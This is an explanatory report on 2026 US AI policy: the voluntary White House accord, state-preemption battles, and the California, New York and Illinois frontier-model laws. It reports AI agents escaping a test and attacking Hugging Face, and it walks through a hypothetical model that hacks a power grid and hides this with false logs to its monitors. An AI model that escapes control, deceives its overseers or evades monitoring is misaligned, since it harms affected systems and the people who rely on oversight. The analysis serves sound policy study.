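On September 29, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" in government usage (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in official communications, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). The order has no direct effect on safety, but it makes official documents harder to read because ordinary chatbots now have nearly the same name as the superintelligence that researchers worry about.

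On the same day, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of controls:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
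2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord is broader than the June order. It deals with alignment and unintended hacking, the main accident risks, while the government's own tests concentrate on cyber capabilities. The layers resemble risk management at banks, where one team does the work, a second checks it and outsiders check both.

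But the government has no role in any of the four layers. The auditor reports its findings to a committee of the company's own board, so the accord helps most when directors want to hear bad news. According to Basu, *The New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An independent auditor and board committee might have made those warnings harder to ignore, or executives might have dismissed them too.

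CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) quotes Trump calling the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei signed but called the accord only "a start".

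### Which measures bind anyone?

The table sets out who must obey each federal measure and how much of it the public can see.

| Measure | Binding or voluntary | Public or secret |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting under Executive Order 14110 (October 2023 to January 2025) | Binding on developers | Rules public; reports went to the government |
| Executive Order 14179 (January 2025) | Binding on agencies only | Public |
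| CAISI testing agreements (renamed June 2025) | Voluntary | No guarantee that results become public |
| AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Directs agencies; voluntary for developers | Public |
| Testing under Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Voluntary for developers | Order public; tests classified; framework unpublished as of September 10 |
| Export-control directive to Anthropic (June 2026) | Binding on one company | Text secret |
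| "Super Intelligence" naming order (September 2026) | Binding on agencies only | Public |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Voluntary | Public |

Of the measures in the table added since January 2025, only the directive to Anthropic forced a frontier developer to do something, and its text is not public.

The word "voluntary" may also understate the pressure on companies to take part in the testing. TechTarget suggests that participation may be an unofficial requirement for businesses with government contracts. After what happened to Anthropic, other developers also have reason to fear that refusing will bring them a directive too. Such pressure can make a voluntary system more effective than its written terms suggest, but it depends on what officials want, and a company cannot easily challenge a demand that nobody has formally made.

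### Is this a lighter form of safety policy?

The administration says it is protecting the country without slowing the industry. JURIST reports that officials contrast Biden's "top-down" approach with Trump's work "hand-in-hand with American industry". On the day of the accord, Vice President JD Vance also argued for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the June order as protecting critical infrastructure while keeping America in the lead.

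Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to government testing without a law requiring it, and companies may share more with officials who cannot punish them. The June order also improves on Biden's in one respect. Biden's initial threshold was based on the amount of computing used to train a model, which is only a rough guide to its danger, and developers keep getting more ability from the same computing power. Under the June order, the NSA is supposed to measure the ability itself. Nitansha Bansal, in the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, thinks the order could mark a formal shift from "AI innovation at all costs" to "AI innovation with caution".

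Critics reply that companies are least likely to cooperate when their models are dangerous. A company can decline to let the NSA examine its model, and it has much more reason to decline than a company with a safe model if it suspects its own is dangerous, has spent billions of dollars on it and expects a rival to release one next month. The Congressional Research Service raises the possibility that companies will decline, and adds that the framework could also miss dangers if the NSA defines covered models too narrowly or if reviews are too short. The accord has the same weakness, because a signatory that skipped its outside audit would risk embarrassment but face no new government penalties under the accord.

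On accident risk, the critics have the stronger argument. A lighter policy could still have required companies to report serious test failures, as Biden's did, without slowing them much. The administration dropped that requirement, then spent 2026 trying to get companies to share some of the same information voluntarily. Its defenders can fairly say that companies never had to pass a federal safety test under Biden either, so federal requirements were already weak.

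The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Congress could draw on existing proposals, including a House bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would require evaluations of certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which outlines security testing for frontier models.

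## Can Washington stop the states from regulating AI?

Congress can stop the states from regulating AI, but a president cannot do it alone. Congress rejected two attempts in 2025. Since then the administration has relied on lawsuits, funding threats and federal agencies, while a few members of the House have tried to write a national standard that would replace the states' laws on frontier AI.

### How preemption works

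The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption. Congress can pass a statute that expressly bars states from regulating something. Courts can also infer preemption when a company cannot obey both the state and federal laws, when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do, or when Congress has regulated a subject so fully that it left no room for state law. Congress has passed no general law on the safety of frontier models, so a state law on frontier models has little federal law to conflict with.

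An executive order is an instruction to the executive branch, and it can bind anyone else only if a statute or the Constitution gives the president that power. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills because neither gave him the power to do so. Federal agencies can preempt state law through regulations, but only on matters over which Congress has given them authority. Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws does not claim to void any of them. In it, he acknowledges that his administration "must act with the Congress" to create a national standard.

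A federal law can limit the states in three ways:

- A minimum, or floor, is a standard that states may exceed. The federal minimum wage works this way.
- A maximum, or ceiling, is a standard that states may not add to. Federal law bars states from requiring their own version of the nutrition panel on packaged food, for example.
- A freeze stops the states from acting and puts no federal standard in their place. In 1998, Congress barred new state taxes on internet access for three years. It kept extending the ban, and made it permanent in 2016.

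### Congress rejects a freeze twice

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to use the budget bill to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. EPIC, a privacy group, reports in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that opponents included 40 state attorneys general and hundreds of state legislators from both parties. In July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium.

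The White House tried again that winter with the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) explains that the proposal would have overridden most state AI laws without adding any federal rules. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, supported it but conceded on December 2 that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* notes that supporters had twice asked for preemption without offering a meaningful federal standard, and concludes that little or no AI regulation is "a political nonstarter".

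Governors signed the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws after the first vote. If the moratorium had passed, those laws would probably have had no force until 2035, and no federal law would have replaced them.

### What the December 2025 order has achieved

Trump signed his order on December 11, 2025, days after the second defeat. It directed officials to challenge state laws through the courts, federal funding and agency action while they prepared a bill for Congress.

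**Lawsuits.** The order told the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. LexBlog dates the task force's creation to January 9, 2026, and describes the Colorado case as its first visible action. The order suggests arguing that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. Courts strike down state laws that favor local businesses or burden trade between states too heavily. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the pork sold there came from other states. That ruling makes it harder to attack a frontier law merely because it affects companies elsewhere. The order also suggests that some reporting duties violate the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak. This argument may be a greater threat to frontier laws, because they rely heavily on disclosure.

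The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish an evaluation listing the "onerous" state laws that conflict with federal policy. That deadline fell in March 2026, and the department still had not published the list in May, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026). Two of the order's other tools depend on the list.

States on the list are supposed to lose access to part of a federal broadband program. Roll Call's *Trump pledges executive action to counter state AI laws* (2025) puts the whole program at $42.5 billion, but the threat covers only money for purposes other than building networks. The order also called for agencies to consider a stronger condition, under which a state would get certain grants only if it signed a binding agreement not to enforce its AI law while the money lasted. A frontier law could then remain on the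 books but go unenforced. Both conditions are open to challenge, since Congress controls federal spending and agencies can add only the terms that its statutes allow.

**Agency action.** The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Of the order's tools, this one would overlap most with the frontier laws. But the FCC's deadline starts only when the Commerce Department publishes its list, and it is doubtful that the FCC, which regulates communications networks, has authority over AI models. The Federal Trade Commission had to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs. Such a policy statement does not bind courts and would hardly affect laws about safety testing.

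**A proposal for Congress.** The White House released its legislative framework on March 20, 2026, and asked Congress to enact it by the end of the year, according to the law firm Proskauer. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reports that the framework would shield developers from some lawsuits, preempt state laws on developers' liability and create no new rulemaking agency. The December order required this proposal to spare state laws on child safety, data centers and states' own use of AI. Those exemptions limit only what the White House may ask of Congress, so they do not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law.

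### The fight over Colorado's law

Colorado passed a law in 2024 that required developers and users of AI to disclose and prevent discrimination by systems that help decide who gets a mortgage, a job or a university place. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side. The department objected that the law exempted algorithms designed to increase diversity or redress historic discrimination. It also said America's success in the AI race depends on "removing barriers to innovation and adoption".

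No court decided whether they were right. The company, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, jointly asked for a pause because the legislature might change the law. A magistrate judge agreed four days later, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement. Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the original law, due to take effect on June 30, never will. The new law focuses on transparency and consumer rights and takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless the lawsuit delays it.

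The administration can take only part of the credit for the new text. ArcaMax, a news syndicator, traces it to a task force of tech companies, business groups, unions and progressive organizations that Polis convened and that began work in late 2025, months before xAI sued. Polis had also supported the ten-year moratorium, and Jenner & Block describes Weiser as already skeptical of the law he was defending. The lawsuit therefore challenged a law that state officials were already open to changing. A state that wanted to keep its law could make the government argue the case to a judgment.

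The dispute may not be over. EPIC thinks the rewrite may have made some or all of xAI's claims moot, but McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked* predicts that xAI and the Justice Department will challenge the new law too. Either way, the case has little bearing on accident risk, because a law about biased hiring software doesn't help keep a frontier model under control.

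### The bills that offer something in return

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which combined preemption with federal safety duties. An earlier draft bill, Ball's (2025) *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, had paired transparency rules for frontier systems with a three-year "national learning period" free of state regulation.

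The Obernolte–Trahan draft would bar states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people use AI, and general laws and the right to sue for damages would remain. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that, according to a document from Trahan's office, the bill would "federalize" the three state frontier laws, but that the bill itself does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

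In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a safety framework and follow it. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists the other duties. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents to CAISI, the federal testing body, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. They would also have to hire a private auditor, licensed by CAISI, to check whether they follow their framework and whether it is good enough. Fines could reach $1 million a day, and both the U.S. attorney general and state attorneys general could sue.

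The audits go well beyond the voluntary accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September, because the auditors would report to the government as well as to the company's board. Their weakness is that the developer hires the auditor, and nobody could sue the auditor for losses caused by a model it had approved. The auditor's main reason to be strict would be the fear of losing its license.

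Safety groups liked the draft's duties but objected to its preemption of state laws. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained to Roll Call that the draft turned the current floor into "a federal ceiling". The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI but opposed passing it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. Three years is a long time in this field. GPT-4 was less than three months old three years before the draft appeared.

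Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes a narrower preemption clause that covers only transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of the state frontier laws, which the summary names as the clause's targets. The new clause also has no expiry date, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an online commentary on the bill.

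The revised bill would also let the Commerce Department suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90. The department would have to state its reasons, justify the order at a hearing if the developer asked for one, defend it in court if necessary, and send it to Congress. The secret directive that took two of Anthropic's models off the market in June included none of these protections. The bill would make this process the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but an administration might still get around it by giving a different reason, such as export control.

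One definition in the bill is surprisingly lenient. Auditors would ask whether a developer's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with enormous expected benefits could pass while remaining very dangerous.

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* identifies another flaw in the bill, which is that the preemption doesn't depend on the federal duties. If a company persuaded a court that the bill's disclosure rules violated the First Amendment, those rules would fall, but the ban on state disclosure rules would remain permanently, with no federal rules in their place. The commentary says one sentence would fix this.

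LegiScan's *US HB9925* showed the bill still in committee in September. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated version and said that the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. If that text lets states keep or pass stricter laws, it would change the federal standard from a maximum to a minimum. The July bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, unless it passes first.

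| Proposal | What states would lose | Federal safety duties in return | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, 2025 | Power to regulate AI, for ten years | None | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Defense bill, December 2025 | Most AI laws | None | Negotiators left it out |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws aimed at AI development, for three years | Safety frameworks, incident reports, licensed auditors | Sponsors revised it |
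| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, with no end date | Similar duties, plus emergency orders | In committee in September; update announced in November |

### The arguments for and against

The December order's main objection is that companies face "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", which hurts start-ups most because they cannot afford a compliance department. This is a reasonable objection to laws like Colorado's, which reach many ordinary businesses, but a poor one to frontier laws, whose heaviest duties fall on a handful of very rich companies. The states have also not diverged widely on frontier safety. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank report, finds that the most demanding state bills failed and that those that passed are modest and mirror what the industry already does. The report agrees that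 a single federal framework could cut compliance costs, but three similar laws are not a heavy burden for such rich companies.

A better argument for preemption is that frontier safety is a national matter. A model that helps someone build a biological weapon endangers people in every state, and Washington has classified intelligence and expert testers that no state can match. Californians also should not set the rules for everyone else merely because the developers are based there. But these are reasons to pass a federal law, and they don't justify stopping the states before one exists.

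Opponents answer that states act faster than Congress. Carson calls state lawmakers a "backstop" during the years Congress has stalled. States can also try different rules, which limits the damage from a bad one and lets other states copy a good one. The sponsors of the 2026 bills could build on the state laws.

The risk of abuse of power is another reason to keep the states involved. A president who controls the only regulator can go easy on friendly companies and punish unfriendly ones. State officials answer to different voters, and the president cannot fire them. Both 2026 bills keep part of this protection by letting state attorneys general enforce the federal rules, including against companies the administration would prefer to leave alone. But state officials could not write a new rule if a new danger appeared and Washington ignored it.

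### When preemption weakens the case for an American lead

A freeze on state AI laws would weaken the claim that American AI leadership is safer, because it would remove the only laws that now require frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and would concentrate authority over AI in Washington. The administration's support for a freeze is also stronger evidence that it is not being cautious than its repeal of Biden's reporting rules. An official could support the repeal because they thought those rules were badly designed, but that would less easily explain stopping states from writing better ones.

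A strong federal standard would do the opposite, even as a ceiling. Licensed auditors and a power to stop a dangerous model would reduce accident risk more than a state law that mainly requires disclosure, and they would cover developers in all 50 states. The FRONTIER Act would probably be a good trade on accident risk if its sponsors tied the preemption to the federal duties. The trade is closer on abuse of power. The bill would put limits on emergency orders that federal officials now lack, but it would also leave the states unable to respond if a later administration appointed regulators who were unwilling to use their powers. A floor would avoid that problem but give up some of the uniformity that the industry wants.

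## What do the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws require?

The three laws require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report their most serious incidents to the state. The framework describes how a developer tests for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. None of the laws lets a state take a dangerous model off the market. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027.

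SB 53 was California's second attempt at a frontier AI law. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that aimed to prevent catastrophic harms. Newsom then asked a group of experts to propose a different approach, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Wiener's new bill was weakened before Newsom signed it in September 2025. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes this to lobbying by the tech industry. A California Legislature analysis lists late amendments that cut the top fine from $10 million to $1 million.

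New York and Illinois copied much of California's law. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois enacted its law in July. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three laws as using the same core template.

### Who and what the laws cover

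GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* define their scope in nearly identical words. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the same threshold as in Biden's revoked order. Operations used in later fine-tuning count toward the total. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

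The laws don't cover companies that only use other developers' models or build products on them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains this for New York, where a bank that builds a chatbot on Claude has no obligations under the RAISE Act. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold must report incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, but only large developers can be fined for hiding an incident.

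The laws deal with "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
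- evade the control of its developer or user.

### What developers must publish

A large developer must explain in its framework how it handles ten subjects, including deciding whether a model is dangerously capable, protecting unreleased weights from theft, using outside evaluators, and managing risks from its internal use of its models. It must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

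A large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a new frontier model, though it can redact trade secrets and security details. It must separately send the state confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months. This matters because a model can cause harm before it is released.

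The laws let each company set its own safety standard. As the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted, SB 53 sets no standards of its own and only requires developers to explain what they do. But a company breaks the law if it violates its own framework or makes a materially false statement about following it. This makes voluntary commitments binding, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to recommend vague ones, which are harder to violate. New York tries to limit this problem by requiring companies to describe their methods "in detail".

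### Which incidents they must report

All three laws define a critical safety incident as any of these:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

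Only the last of these covers a near miss. Late amendments to SB 53 narrowed some of the categories to cases of actual harm, according to the California Legislature's analysis.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Public documents | Framework; risk summaries for new models | Same | Same, plus audit reports |
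| Incident reports | Within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services | Within 72 hours, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Within 72 hours, to the state emergency agency and the attorney general |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | Within 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Same | Same |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for safety staff; anonymous internal channel | No provision | Similar to California |
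| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Who can seek the fine | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

The deadlines also start at different moments. California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe one has happened, which makes it harder to delay a report by prolonging an internal investigation.

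### Whistleblowers, registration and audits

SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing or silencing employees who warn the attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. If an employee sues and shows that the warning contributed to the punishment, the company must prove it would have done the same thing anyway. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

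These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The late amendments removed protection for contractors. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports criticism that the changes left out people who might see a danger first. For example, a product engineer who notices that a model is evading its monitors may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects employees who report a violation of SB 53, but the engineer may have noticed a danger that isn't a violation.

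New York added registration. From January, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and the fine for not filing is $1,000 a day. New York also gave the new office power to write rules, including rules that require more reporting. This power may matter more than registration, because the office could use it to close a gap without waiting for the legislature.

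Illinois requires the same kind of registration and an annual independent audit, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies as the first such audit mandate in any state. The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

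The auditor checks whether a company complies with the act, including whether it follows its own framework, and examines its internal controls. The auditor does not have to decide whether the framework is good enough. An audit could therefore expose a developer that skipped promised tests, but one that had promised very little could pass.

### A worked example

Suppose a large developer based in San Francisco has customers in all three states. At 9 a.m. on Monday, March 6, 2028, its staff confirm that a frontier model they use to write software has been breaking into a power company's network without being asked to. Nobody is hurt, but the model hid the break-ins for two weeks by sending false logs to the company's monitoring system.

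This is probably a critical safety incident, because the model deceived its developer outside a test and gained access to a system whose failure could be catastrophic. The developer would then have these deadlines:

1. **Tuesday, 9 a.m.** If the model could be about to cut power to a hospital, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. All three laws require this.
2. **Thursday, 9 a.m.** It must report to New York's Department of Financial Services office, and to Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general.
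3. **Tuesday, March 21.** It must report to California's Office of Emergency Services.

Each report would briefly describe the incident, give its date and explain why it qualifies. The developer would probably send them all on Thursday, so California would also get its warning sooner because of the New York and Illinois laws.

The public might learn nothing about the incident for months, because all three states exempt incident reports from public-records requests and publish only anonymized information once a year. The incident would probably first appear in the annual reports due around January 1, 2029.

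Suppose the developer's framework had promised that a person would check the model's logs every week, and nobody did. The attorneys general of the three states could each seek up to $1 million for a first violation, or $3 million in total. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in less than three hours. The Illinois auditor should also find the missed checks at the next annual audit, and the published report could embarrass the company more than the fines would. But none of the three laws would require the developer to switch the model off or warn the power company.

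If the model had not tried to hide, the developer would not have to report the break-in under these laws, even though it would still have lost control of the model. This is because nobody was injured, the model would have deceived nobody, and the damage would be far below $1 billion even if repairs cost $50 million.

### The first real test

The second version of the example resembles a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 AI agents found a shared message board and 700 of them joined the attack. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing.

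At a state hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The Institute for Law & AI considered all three laws and thought it "far from clear" whether the attack had to be reported. The uncertainty mainly concerns deception. Lawyers could disagree about whether the models deceived OpenAI or merely escaped its notice. They could also disagree about whether the test was designed to elicit the models' behavior, because OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company.

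The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites Politico's reporting that the incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules, and adds that similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either. This is a serious failure, because a reporting system is most useful when it reveals problems before they kill anyone. The state found out about the attack because OpenAI chose to disclose it, and a company with more to hide might not have.

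SB 53 leaves a company's duties under other laws intact, so an incident that falls outside its narrow definition can still lead to a lawsuit. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and had subpoenaed OpenAI by early October, as Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. In November he sued, alleging that OpenAI's lack of safeguards led to the attack, according to Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*.

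Little else is known about compliance. New York and Illinois cannot enforce their laws until January. California's first annual summary of incident reports, which will not identify companies, is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

The attack has also prompted calls for stricter rules. Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed the earlier bill, Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules that revive parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). On November 18, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even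 stronger* (2026) announced next steps toward mandatory safety standards. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reports that Bonta and a state senator have since introduced a bill to slow AI development with "speed limits". Mandatory standards would be a major change because California, rather than the companies, would decide what counts as safe enough.

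### Do these laws replace federal rules?

Some lawyers think the three state laws largely substitute for federal regulation. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls them "essentially a national framework". People in any state can read a safety framework that a company publishes on its website, and a developer is unlikely to train a separate, less carefully tested model for users outside California. Other states have also begun to copy parts of these laws. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that Connecticut has adopted similar whistleblower protections with the same thresholds.

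The states have also replaced much of the reporting that Trump ended when he revoked Biden's executive order. SB 53 requires large developers to publicly describe their security practices and summarize their test results. It does not require advance notice of training runs, and experts can learn less from summaries than from full results. But SB 53 is a statute, so a new governor cannot revoke it alone.

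The state laws are much weaker than federal powers over dangerous models, such as the one the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June. A state attorney general can sue for a fine after a company breaks a rule, but no state official can use the laws to stop a release. The states also lack access to the federal government's classified tests, so they depend heavily on what developers tell them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, calls the law "a critical first step" but says California still needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure it hears enough about serious incidents.

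The lawmakers behind the three laws seem to agree that the laws are not enough. In September, Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois called on the leading AI companies to form an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They would have less need to ask if they had the power to compel the companies.

Defenders of the laws can reply that disclosure changes conduct even when fines are small, because it gives courts, journalists and employees something to check. The Future of Life Institute warns, according to KQED, that many frontier developers are quietly walking back their safety commitments. Under SB 53, a large developer can still weaken its framework, but it must publish the change and justify it. A documented broken promise would also help an attorney general in a lawsuit. This argument is good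 for companies that care about their reputations, but less persuasive for a company that expects to win a decisive lead by taking a risk, because losing would hurt it much more than a fine or a bad news story.

All three laws allow officials to pass incident reports to other authorities, including the federal government. A state could therefore receive a warning, and the federal government could investigate it with classified tools or order the model shut down. This would reduce accident risk more than either government could alone, but only if federal officials were willing to act.

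The laws also allow federal rules to replace some of their requirements. California and New York can let developers follow an equivalent or stricter federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's, and Illinois can do something similar if the federal rule also requires audits. If Congress passed a rule that met these conditions and the states accepted it, developers would have to satisfy only one set of incident-reporting rules. This weakens the complaint that the states are determined to impose their own system on the country.

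The laws do much less about abuse of power. Their definition of catastrophic risk covers mass casualties and enormous property damage, not surveillance or political repression, and it excludes lawful activity by the federal government. A developer that helped an administration monitor its critics would not have to report this as a critical safety incident. The laws help mainly by keeping state officials involved, since a state attorney general like California's Rob Bonta can sue an AI company without federal approval.

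## How careful are American AI companies without federal rules?

American AI companies vary widely in how careful they are. OpenAI and Anthropic test their models extensively, publish many of the results and make the AI agents that cheat least. In 2026, outside reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. The more careful companies have also weakened their safety promises, and Anthropic cited the political climate as one reason.

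No federal law sets how safe a model must be, but these companies do face some pressure. State law requires the largest to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and federal officials make requests that are hard to refuse. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the government asked it to, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December, a White House task force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

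### What safety work consists of

Before releasing a frontier model, a careful developer tests whether it can, for example, guide a novice through making a pathogen, break into a protected network or do the work of an AI researcher. The results can be hard to interpret. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but more powerful models are available by the time such trials end.

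In safety frameworks, developers promise to add safeguards if these tests show that a model has crossed a certain threshold. Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons include classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic published the first safety framework in 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research group GovAI.

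Developers usually publish their test results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model and describes its abilities and known faults. They choose which tests to run and which results to include, so outside evaluators, such as the UK government's AI Security Institute, provide a useful check.

Alignment researchers try to make models pursue what their developers intend, so that safety does not depend entirely on blocking bad outputs. Alignment is probably the least mature part of AI safety work. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Fortune (2026) reports that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent.

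### Do companies keep their promises?

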